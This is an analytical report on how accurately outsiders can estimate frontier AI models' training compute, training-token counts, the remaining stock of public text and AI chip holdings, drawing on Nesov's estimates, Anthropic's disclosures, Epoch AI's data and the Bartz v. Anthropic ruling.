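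Nesov inferred the use of 8-bit arithmetic from a chip that did not yet exist when Anthropic trained Opus 4. Nvidia designed Rubin, its 2026 generation, to run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, up from twice as fast on earlier chips. Nesov took this as a sign that large developers pre-train in 8-bit. They may well do so on Rubin, but that is weak evidence of what Anthropic did on older hardware.

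To estimate the model's size, Nesov needed a ratio of training tokens to active parameters. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 suggested that about 40 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute in a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Research on sparse models suggested tripling the ratio, to 120, for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token. At that ratio, 3×10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with 650 billion active parameters.

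After Anthropic's statement, the estimate had to fall by at least a factor of three, assuming that the statement's "most" included the Opus 4 models released in 2026. Changing only the number format would have left it at 1.5×10^26, still too high, so Nesov also halved the assumed number of chips, to about 25,000. Those two changes account for the whole reduction to 7.5×10^25. Nesov's other two changes, to the token ratio and to the utilisation when the model serves customers, keep the smaller total consistent with Anthropic's prices.

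| | Original | A quarter of the compute, nothing else changed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3×10^26 | 7.5×10^25 | 7.5×10^25 |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 325 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 39 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The last row shows why checking the original estimate against prices and profit margins had not revealed the error. The cost of processing a prompt depends on the number of active parameters divided by the utilisation. Dividing 650 billion by 0.6 gives about 1,080 billion, as does dividing 325 billion by 0.3, and 450 billion by 0.4 gives 1,125 billion. All three models would therefore cost Anthropic about the same to run and earn about the same profit at its published prices. A model half the size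 of the original estimate would also have passed the check, assuming half the utilisation.

The revised figure is also partly Nesov's choice. Anthropic's ceiling required cutting the estimate by a factor of three, and Nesov cut it by a factor of four. Cutting it by a factor of ten, to 3×10^25 FLOP, would imply about 290 billion active parameters at 60 training tokens per parameter, and a serving utilisation of about 0.27, which is low but possible.

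Nesov's figures for other models assumed the same duration, utilisation and number format, so revising those assumptions changes all of them. The original series gave 6×10^26 FLOP for the largest models of 2025 and 1.3×10^27 for those of 2026, which Nesov linked to Mythos 5. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov instead uses 3×10^26 for Fable 5. That is less than a quarter of the 2026 figure, and Anthropic has disclosed nothing about the model.

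### The misses compared

The table sets these estimates beside what the developers said. For comparison, it includes two models from Epoch AI's test of its score-based method.

| Model | Outside estimate (FLOP) | Developer's figure (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4×10^25 to 10^26 (LessWrong) | 1.4 to 3.6×10^25, converted from cost | 1.1 to 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10^26 or more (implied by the remark to Mollick) | Below 10^26 | Above 1 (bound only) |
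| Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | 3×10^26 (Nesov) | Below 10^26, if among the "most" | Above 3 (bound only) |
| Mythos 5 | 1.3×10^27 (Nesov) | None | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.6×10^25 (Epoch AI) | 3.8×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.5×10^25 (Epoch AI) | 7.9×10^24 | 1.9 |

Nesov gave no interval for Opus 4, so whether the miss was surprising depends on how uncertain the estimate should have been. Under Epoch AI's grades, an estimate made when the chips, duration and number format are undisclosed would be "likely" at best, which means a 90 per cent interval extending a factor of 10 either way. Around 3×10^26, that interval runs from 3×10^25 to 3×10^27, and the revised figure is well inside it. If errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a true value below 10^26 was about 22 per cent. For an estimate graded "confident", whose interval extends a factor of 3 either way, the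 chance would have been 5 per cent.

Nesov gave Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 a single estimate because they probably share most of their pre-training, so an error in it counts as one miss. One miss with a probability of 22 per cent is unremarkable, whereas three independent misses would have a probability of about 1 per cent.

The table offers only weak evidence that outside estimates tend to be too high. Every miss on a Claude model is too high, but those are three rows about one developer. Epoch AI's two score-based estimates err in opposite directions, and Inflection's remark about GPT-4 would put that model's training compute about a fifth above Epoch AI's estimate.

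Outside estimates of the same model also disagree with each other. Nesov, in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, puts GPT-4.5 at about 3×10^26 FLOP, or twice that if OpenAI trained it in 8-bit, while Epoch AI lists it at 6.4×10^25. For GPT-4o, Nesov implies about 2×10^26, four times the top of Epoch AI's 80 per cent range. Two careful estimators can differ by a factor of five or more, so the true figure could be well below one estimate and above the other. Dividing Nesov's figures by four, as for Opus 4, would bring them close to Epoch AI's, but that may be a coincidence. OpenAI has confirmed neither set, and Nesov's GPT-4.5 figure already assumes 16-bit arithmetic, so a factor of two in the Opus 4 correction would not apply to it.

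The disclosure is also relevant to Epoch AI's 2025 projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The projection ranged from about 10 to 80, depending on investment in the largest run, the number of models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest in size. The low end is more plausible given that a leading developer keeps most of its models below 10^26 FLOP, but one company's releases aren't enough to establish a worldwide count.

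### Why the estimates ran high

Some of the error comes from how companies advertise chips. Nesov complains that reports of a cluster's computing power use whatever number format and sparsity setting the writer chose. Sparsity is a mode in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic, which doubles its rated speed. Sellers have a reason to quote the largest number. An outsider who uses a sparse 8-bit rating to estimate the compute for a 16-bit run without sparsity overestimates it by a factor of four. The opposite mistake is less likely because the lower numbers appear less often in headlines.

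Anthropic's explanation is algorithmic efficiency. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities, and McCandlish credits them with much of the recent progress. Such gains would mislead anyone who infers compute from what a model can do. On Anthropic's index, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with almost no change in pre-training loss. Someone estimating compute from the scores alone would have concluded that each model was larger than the last. The reinforcement learning behind those gains does use compute, but Anthropic's remark to Mollick rules out a total of 10^26 FLOP for 3.7 Sonnet.

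Outsiders cannot see much of the gain in efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, using the better datasets had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and using the better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. A cleaner dataset does not change how many chips a developer buys, how fast the finished model writes or what it costs to serve, so outsiders could not detect it from the usual clues. However, Patel and Han's largest runs used only a ten-millionth of the compute of the frontier models at issue here, and they judged their models on fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

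Evidence from frontier models points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Larger runs, better methods or both could explain the change. Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

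Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a loss of 0.243 in September, lower than the 0.248 Fable 5.1 reached a month earlier, although the Fable models are larger. Nesov takes this as a sign that Anthropic had found methods that lower loss about as much as tripling the compute would. If so, estimating the compute for Opus 5.5 from its loss, using the older models as a guide, would give a figure about three times too high.

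But efficiency cannot directly explain Nesov's error on Opus 4, because he based that estimate on chips and time, and better algorithms do not change how much arithmetic 50,000 chips perform in three months. They can matter indirectly, by changing how many chips a developer gives to one run. For the 2026 models, Nesov assumed that a leading company used 300 megawatts of its 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity for pre-training, a share of 15 to 30 per cent. If research on better methods is more useful than a larger run, the company will move chips from the run to experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with a company using a lot of it outside its final runs.

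Outsiders already knew, without Anthropic telling them, that efficiency was improving. *My picture of the present in AI* had put algorithmic progress at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress. But outsiders had no way to turn that general belief into a lower figure for a particular model.

### Whether to believe the disclosures

Each of these disclosures came from a company with something to gain. Amodei gave the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn attention for training a strong model cheaply. He was arguing that DeepSeek's savings were ordinary for the industry and made controls on chip exports to China more important. A low figure for Anthropic's own model helped that case. The December 2026 statement was part of an argument about which measures should govern the pace of AI development, and it supported Kaplan's view that a training run's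 total FLOP is a poor measure. It also makes Anthropic look efficient, which appeals to customers and investors.

Anthropic's interests are mixed, though. The company wants a lower legal threshold, which it says would probably cover more Claude models. It also gave competitors a clue about how good its methods are. A false statement would be risky too, since many employees must know the true totals. These are reasons not to dismiss the ceiling, but vague terms such as "most" and "a few" could easily create a favourable impression without being false.

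Selection is harder to correct for. A developer may want to deny an estimate that is far too high, particularly if it makes the company look wasteful or brings a model under a law. A developer whose compute has been underestimated has less reason to speak up. Public corrections would then mostly concern overestimates, even if outside errors were evenly split. Three corrections in one direction from one company could therefore reflect either this selection or a real bias in the estimates.

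Even if the bias is real for Anthropic, it may not apply to other developers. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledges that it cannot see their data. If Anthropic is right, dividing estimates for OpenAI or Google by the same factor would make them too low.

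## How well can outsiders estimate the data a run uses and the data that remains?

Counting the operations in a training run requires knowing how many tokens the model processed. Developers of downloadable models often publish that number, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep it secret for their leading models. Recent published counts range from about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is a fair first guess for developers that don't publish theirs. Estimates of how much text is still available are much rougher. Epoch AI raised its estimate about thirtyfold between 2022 and 2024.

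### Published token counts

Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek all publish pre-training token counts. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion tokens, twice the previous generation's count. Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, gives about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for the larger Maverick. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the Pro model and 32 trillion for the smaller Flash.

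A token count is of little use for estimating training compute without the model's size. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to a flagship with 22 billion active parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives an estimate of 1.3×10^23 FLOP for the smallest and 4.8×10^24 for the flagship, about 37 times as much. Many developers withhold the size as well. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points in 2025 for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size.

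Even the companies that publish token counts say little about what data the tokens came from. Wan and colleagues class Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta as relatively opaque, with an average score of 30 out of 100. Meta named none of its largest public datasets, so it got no credit for identifying them.

Disclosures under the EU's AI Act give outsiders only a rough idea of how much text a model was trained on. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers list their main sources, including the web domains that supplied the most text, but report the amount of text only by choosing one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Every model named above belongs in the top band, except possibly Llama 4, whose counts mix text and images. An outsider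 who knew that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters could infer from that band that training took at least 2.9×10^24 FLOP, but could not infer a maximum. That minimum is less than a third of the 9.7×10^24 FLOP that the true token count implies. The summary is more useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a developer scraped its site. The Commission's AI Office can ask providers for the number of data points, but that documentation is not public.

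### Guessing an undisclosed count

One common method works backwards from compute. Experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 suggested that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining this ratio with the usual rule for compute gives:

tokens ≈ √(20/6 × training compute)

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, rewritten in 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues apply this reasoning to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assume roughly 5×10^25 FLOP of compute and estimate about 13 trillion tokens.

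The method does badly on models whose counts are public. The last column below shows what an outsider would guess from the compute implied by each model's published figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Published tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Guess at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 11 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 4.0 trillion |
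| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,350 | 3.7 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 1,290 | 2.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 5.7 trillion |

The guess for Llama 3.1 is 1.4 times too low, and the others are 6 to 11 times too low. Part of the gap comes from "overtraining", or using more data than this ratio gives. The other four models are also sparse, but even with Nesov's ratio of 120 for sparse models, their guesses would be 2.4 to 4.4 times too low.

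The errors are probably smaller for the largest closed models. Villalobos and colleagues point out that developers overtrain less as models approach the frontier, because the extra training becomes too expensive. They estimate that Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by nearly 100 times and the 70-billion-parameter version by only 10 times.

Estimating a model's token count from rival developers' counts works better. The five models in the table differ 24-fold in active parameters but only 2.6-fold in tokens, so a guess of 25 trillion tokens would have been within a factor of about 1.6 for all of them. A company with a much larger budget may well use more, though. The 60 trillion tokens in the GPT-5 example would be 50% more than the highest count in the table. A token count derived from a compute estimate can't be used to check that estimate, because any error in the estimate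 carries over to the count.

### What "tokens used" can mean

Some published figures count distinct tokens, and others count every token the model processed. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a chart of Epoch AI's data, counts only unique data points. If a model made four passes over its dataset, a compute estimate that uses the chart's figure and assumes one pass will be too low by a factor of four.

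Developers usually make at most four passes over their training data, according to Villalobos and colleagues. They cite experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repetition could make up for losing as much as 75 per cent of the text. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens might therefore have used only 7.5 trillion tokens of distinct text. DeepSeek describes a corpus of "more than 32T" tokens and a 33-trillion-token run, which suggests about one pass on average. Some sources, such as textbooks, could still have been used five times and some web pages not at all.

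Developers also prepare more text than they use. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American start-up Arcee AI, describes a training run that used 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix. An outsider who assumed the run used the whole mix would overestimate its compute by 18 per cent. This error is small compared with the others, but earlier stages of filtering discard far more text.

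Synthetic text makes it harder to estimate how much human writing a run used. Arcee's developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for their dataset. Alibaba used older Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3, and other models to extract trillions more from PDF files. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives no exact total for either, so outsiders can't tell how much of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens was ordinary human text from the web. DeepSeek also has to deal with unwanted machine-written text in its web data, and filters out pages generated in bulk.

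Training on a synthetic token takes as much compute as training on a human one, but generating the synthetic token takes additional compute. In a study of the limits on AI growth to 2030, Epoch AI considered a developer that replaces all its natural data with synthetic data good enough to train a model with ten times the generator's training compute. It estimated that generating the data would take about as much compute as the training run. An outsider who counted only the training run would miss about half of the total compute. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative, and nobody had yet used such a method successfully for frontier pre-training.

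In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and the model writes most of the text. If a developer supplies a million problems of 500 tokens each, the dataset contains half a billion tokens. If the model then makes 16 attempts at each problem and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 160 billion tokens. An estimate of "the data" could mean either figure. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a later stage in which DeepSeek trains a separate expert model for each domain, improves it with reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to imitate all the experts. The 33 trillion tokens include none of the data from this stage. The supply of tokens may not be the limit here, since Epoch AI suggests that the limit is partly how fast developers can build good environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises.

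Token counts are also hard to compare when they include images, as Meta's do for Llama 4. Epoch AI notes that one existing model encodes an image as 1,024 tokens, while a more efficient encoding uses the equivalent of about 22 text tokens. The same set of images could therefore count as 1 trillion or 47 trillion tokens. Counts for text vary less, but common ways of splitting text into tokens still produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte.

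### A library of books and the training sets drawn from it

A copyright case offers rare evidence of how much data a frontier developer holds but does not use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The June 2025 ruling on fair use by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic built its collection of books.

Anthropic first downloaded Books3, a pirated set of 196,640 books. It then took at least 5 million copies from one pirate library and 2 million from another, and later bought millions of print books, which contractors cut up and scanned. The company planned to "store everything forever", and it kept books even after deciding never to train on them. Its engineers browsed the collection and copied the books they thought best into "data mixes" for particular models, revising the selection as they went.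 Two models, for example, used different subsets of the scanned print books, each only a fraction of the total scanned.

The court distinguished between holding books and training on them. It held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to stock its library with pirated copies. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) quotes the court's remark about the library: "Not every copy was even necessary nor used for training LLMs."

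The court's order does not say how many books went into any model. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixes, then took it back, and the two sides were still disputing it when the court ruled. Outsiders can still estimate the size of the pirated library. If an average book has 100,000 words, or 125,000 tokens, the 7 million pirated copies hold about 0.9 trillion tokens, including duplicates. That is under 3 per cent of a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. An outsider who knew every title in the library would therefore still know very little about the size of the training run, and would have only a loose upper limit on the number of distinct books used in it.

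### Measuring the stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much human-written text exists for training by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of plain text on a page, then converting the result to tokens. They took the average from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then made two adjustments to the raw total to get an "effective" stock.

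| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw tokens on the indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough to use | about 20 per cent | 10 to 40 per cent |
| Gain from repeated passes | about 4 times | 3 to 5 times |
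| Effective stock | 300 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The ranges for the web and for quality are 95 per cent intervals, while the range for the effective stock is a 90 per cent interval. The central values for quality and repetition are the midpoints of their ranges. Multiplying the first three central values gives 440 trillion. The published figure is 510 trillion because it comes from a simulation in which the page count is more likely to be far too low than far too high.

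The page count is the weakest input, with a range spanning a factor of 12, compared with 1.3 for the text on each page. Villalobos and colleagues expect Google's index to match the size of the searchable web only to within a factor of 2 to 5. Their method also implies that the index has hardly grown in a decade, which they find odd. As a check, they estimated how much text people upload each year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including closed platforms and private messages. The public part should be smaller, so the estimate of 510 trillion is consistent with this check.

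Villalobos and colleagues relied on filtering experiments to account for data quality. One team got better results from web text than from hand-picked collections after removing duplicates and discarding about 30 per cent of the rest as poor quality. Another got its best results by keeping only about a tenth of the original data. Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated that extra passes over the same data could be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much new data. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

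The headline figure of 300 trillion tokens is easy to misread because it includes an allowance for training on the same text several times. Distinct, usable text amounts to nearer 100 trillion tokens, if a fifth of the indexed web is good enough. A single pass through 33 trillion tokens would cover a third of that text but only about a ninth of the 300 trillion figure. Both fractions are correct, so a writer can make the shortage look near or distant by choosing between them.

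### The forecasts and how they have held up

The team's first forecast was much more pessimistic. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Two projections, one based on the growth of datasets and one on the growth of compute, both gave a median date in 2024. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040. The paper also estimated, from a poll of colleagues, a roughly 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

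Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, an article summarising the 2024 version, explains why the estimate rose. The first version assumed that high-quality data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and papers, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Later research showed that well-filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from several passes over the same data raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

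DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are more than three times the entire high-quality stock in the first estimate. Some of them are probably synthetic or repeated, but the first forecast still failed, mainly because it defined useful text too narrowly. That is a reason to distrust the new interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens too. It allows for uncertainty about the number of web pages and the effect of filtering, as understood in 2024, but barely allows for another change in what developers can use, and the last such change was much larger than the interval.

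The 2024 version projects that a single run will use the whole effective stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 80 per cent confidence and a median of 2028. It combines the historical growth of datasets, 2.4 times a year, with a projection based on compute. At that growth rate, tripling the stock would delay exhaustion by only 15 months. The growth rate and the degree of overtraining affect the date more. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the median moves to 2027, and with 100 times it moves to 2025.

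That window has now begun, and published counts are well below the stock and behind the trend. If counts had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached 86 trillion in 2026, more than twice the largest count in the table. DeepSeek's 2026 count is lower than Alibaba's from 2025.

A secret run could be much larger, but Anthropic's recent disclosure makes that unlikely for most of its models. A developer could process 300 trillion tokens with less than 10^26 FLOP only if the model had at most about 56 billion active parameters. That is about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about an eighth of Nesov's revised figure for Opus 4.

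If the largest runs now use 33 to 40 trillion tokens and growth returns to 2.4 times a year, a run will reach 300 trillion in the first half of 2029. At 1.5 times a year, that would happen around 2032. The 2028 median therefore looks somewhat early, although a few undisclosed runs at OpenAI or Google could change that.

Training compute could keep growing after developers reached the data limit. According to the 2024 version, the largest efficient run on the full stock would use about 5×10^28 FLOP, 500 times Anthropic's ceiling for most of its 2026 models. A developer could then enlarge the model while keeping the data fixed. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before they levelled off. Images and video would also add to the supply. Including them, Epoch AI estimates in its study of growth to 2030 that the effective stock will be 400 trillion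 to 20 quadrillion tokens by that year. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, so the estimate gives little support for any particular date for reaching the limit.

### Why data is harder to meter than chips

Text takes up very little storage space. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would fill 144 terabytes, or six large hard drives. The whole indexed web, at 510 trillion tokens, would fit on about 85 such drives in a single rack. By contrast, the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed an estimated 27 megawatts of power according to Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030, or 22 megawatts with the lower allowances for servers and cooling in the study's method notes. An inspector would therefore have little chance of noticing that a box of drives was missing, though they might notice a missing hall of chips.

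Copying makes an inventory of training data close to meaningless. A chip that is busy with one run is unavailable to another, but a developer can use the same dataset in ten runs at once and send a copy abroad while keeping the original. In the *Bartz* case, Anthropic admitted that it had copied each selected book so many times that even estimating the number would be impractical, so outsiders could not count the copies either.

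Developers can also use their models to generate more training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models wrote 100 billion words a day. That comes to about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Alibaba used to train Qwen3. Much of this text would make poor training data, but in mathematics and programming a developer can check the answers automatically and keep the correct ones. Limiting how much data a company could collect would therefore do little to limit what it could train on.

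Token counts also don't measure data quality, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data can substitute for a lot of compute.

Outsiders can more easily put an upper limit on the number of tokens a run processes than on the number a developer has in storage, because processing each token uses chip time. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16,000 H100s can train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 0.9 trillion tokens a day.

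## How well can chips be counted, and how many go into one run?

Chips are easier to count than training text because somebody has to buy them. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Outsiders can therefore estimate total sales to within a factor of about 1.5. They are much less sure who uses the chips, and they mostly have to guess what share of a company's chips trains any one model.

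### From revenue to chips

Nvidia seldom discloses how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. In the nine months to October 2025, Nvidia took in $111 billion from its "compute" products. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price. The price is the weakest part of the estimate, because large buyers negotiate private discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other parts also add to compute revenue. Epoch AI puts the H100 and its upgrade, the H200, at $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, so a billion dollars of revenue could mean anywhere from about 33,000 to 45,000 chips.

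Outside chip counts can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell count, 15 per cent below Huang's, is the fairer test, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly to fit his figures. Epoch AI had also found a bug that made its prices too high and its counts too low, according to its changelog. In H100-equivalents the Hopper excess partly offsets the Blackwell shortfall, leaving the model's total about 7 per cent below Huang's.

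The other chipmakers disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. To count them, Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, then estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on other analysts' figures. Epoch AI describes its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least certain. Most of the 90 per cent intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

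Factory output offers another check. A leading AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimates the share of world capacity for each of the three that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Memory output limits how many chips manufacturers can build, but the limit depends on the mix of chip models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H200 has 141, although each counts as one H100-equivalent. So 141 million gigabytes is enough for 1.76 million H100s or 1 million H200s.

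### The world total and who holds it

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of those were running, depending on how long buyers took to install them.

The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026 would take the total past 50 million.

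The count leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, as Epoch AI notes, along with Nvidia chips sold before 2022. It includes chips that owners have since retired. These errors are probably small, since about two-thirds of the 2025 total was less than a year old.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the biggest owners rent out many of their chips, so a list of users looks quite different. Epoch AI estimates what the five best-resourced developers had available, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

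| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90 per cent interval) | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,740 (1,250–2,190) | Its own figure for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,580 (1,010–2,550) | Google's chip purchases and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 (842–1,720) | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 (606–1,640) | Meta's chip purchases and a rough guess at the lab's share |
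| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203 | 635 (587–787) | Company statements about its data centres |

The central figures for 2025 add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the operational total if that total was 16 million and 51 per cent if it was 12 million. OpenAI's and DeepMind's intervals overlap so much that outsiders cannot tell which had more. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, and including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25 per cent.

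### Checking the counts against power and money

OpenAI said it would end 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and it told investors that Anthropic had 1.4. These figures can't be used to check the chip counts in the table, because Epoch AI calculated both companies' counts from them. The conversion from power to chips could also be far off, because it depends on which chips a company uses. In this calculation, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of server and network equipment. A GB200, which does the work of 2.53 H100s, needs about 2,090. So 1.9 gigawatts could power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI used only H100s, or 2.3 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix.

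Spending is a better test of the power-based estimates. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. From that and typical rental prices, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, only 6 per cent below the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, however, the estimate based on spending is 506,000 and the one based on power is 384,000. The two estimates for 2025 are also not entirely independent. OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatts included cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI thinks they probably did not, partly because including them would imply a chip count that it finds surprisingly low.

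Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. It had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025 but reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI. If both fleets grew steadily between the totals in the table, OpenAI paid about $2.07 per H100-equivalent hour and Anthropic about $1.38. Anthropic may have paid that much less, since it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. Or it may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI may have overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

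Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing reports spending of $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If the $6.8 billion for 2025 covers the same costs, about 66 per cent of it fell in the second half. With steady growth at a constant price, the share would have been about 70 per cent. The lower estimated share is weak evidence for cheap chips over a late rush, though the rush could have come in the last weeks of the year, too late to add much to the bill.

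The 2026 figure supports the same conclusion. Spread over six months, $8.95 billion is about $2.06 million an hour. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, that would rent an average of 1.03 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had when the period began, even though the company was adding chips quickly. At $1.38 it would rent 1.49 million, which is plausible. The filing is compatible with Epoch AI's count, but only if Anthropic was still paying well under $2. Earlier press reports had come close to the $8.95 billion total, putting Anthropic's compute spending at around $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second.

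Cloud contracts are a less reliable guide to chip counts because prices vary. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price works out to about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, more than three times the rate implied for Anthropic in 2025. Using one company's rate to estimate the other's chip count would give a number wrong by the same factor.

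A signed contract may also be a poor guide to a company's current compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the total value of the contracts named in the filing at roughly $800 billion, but some run until 2036. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

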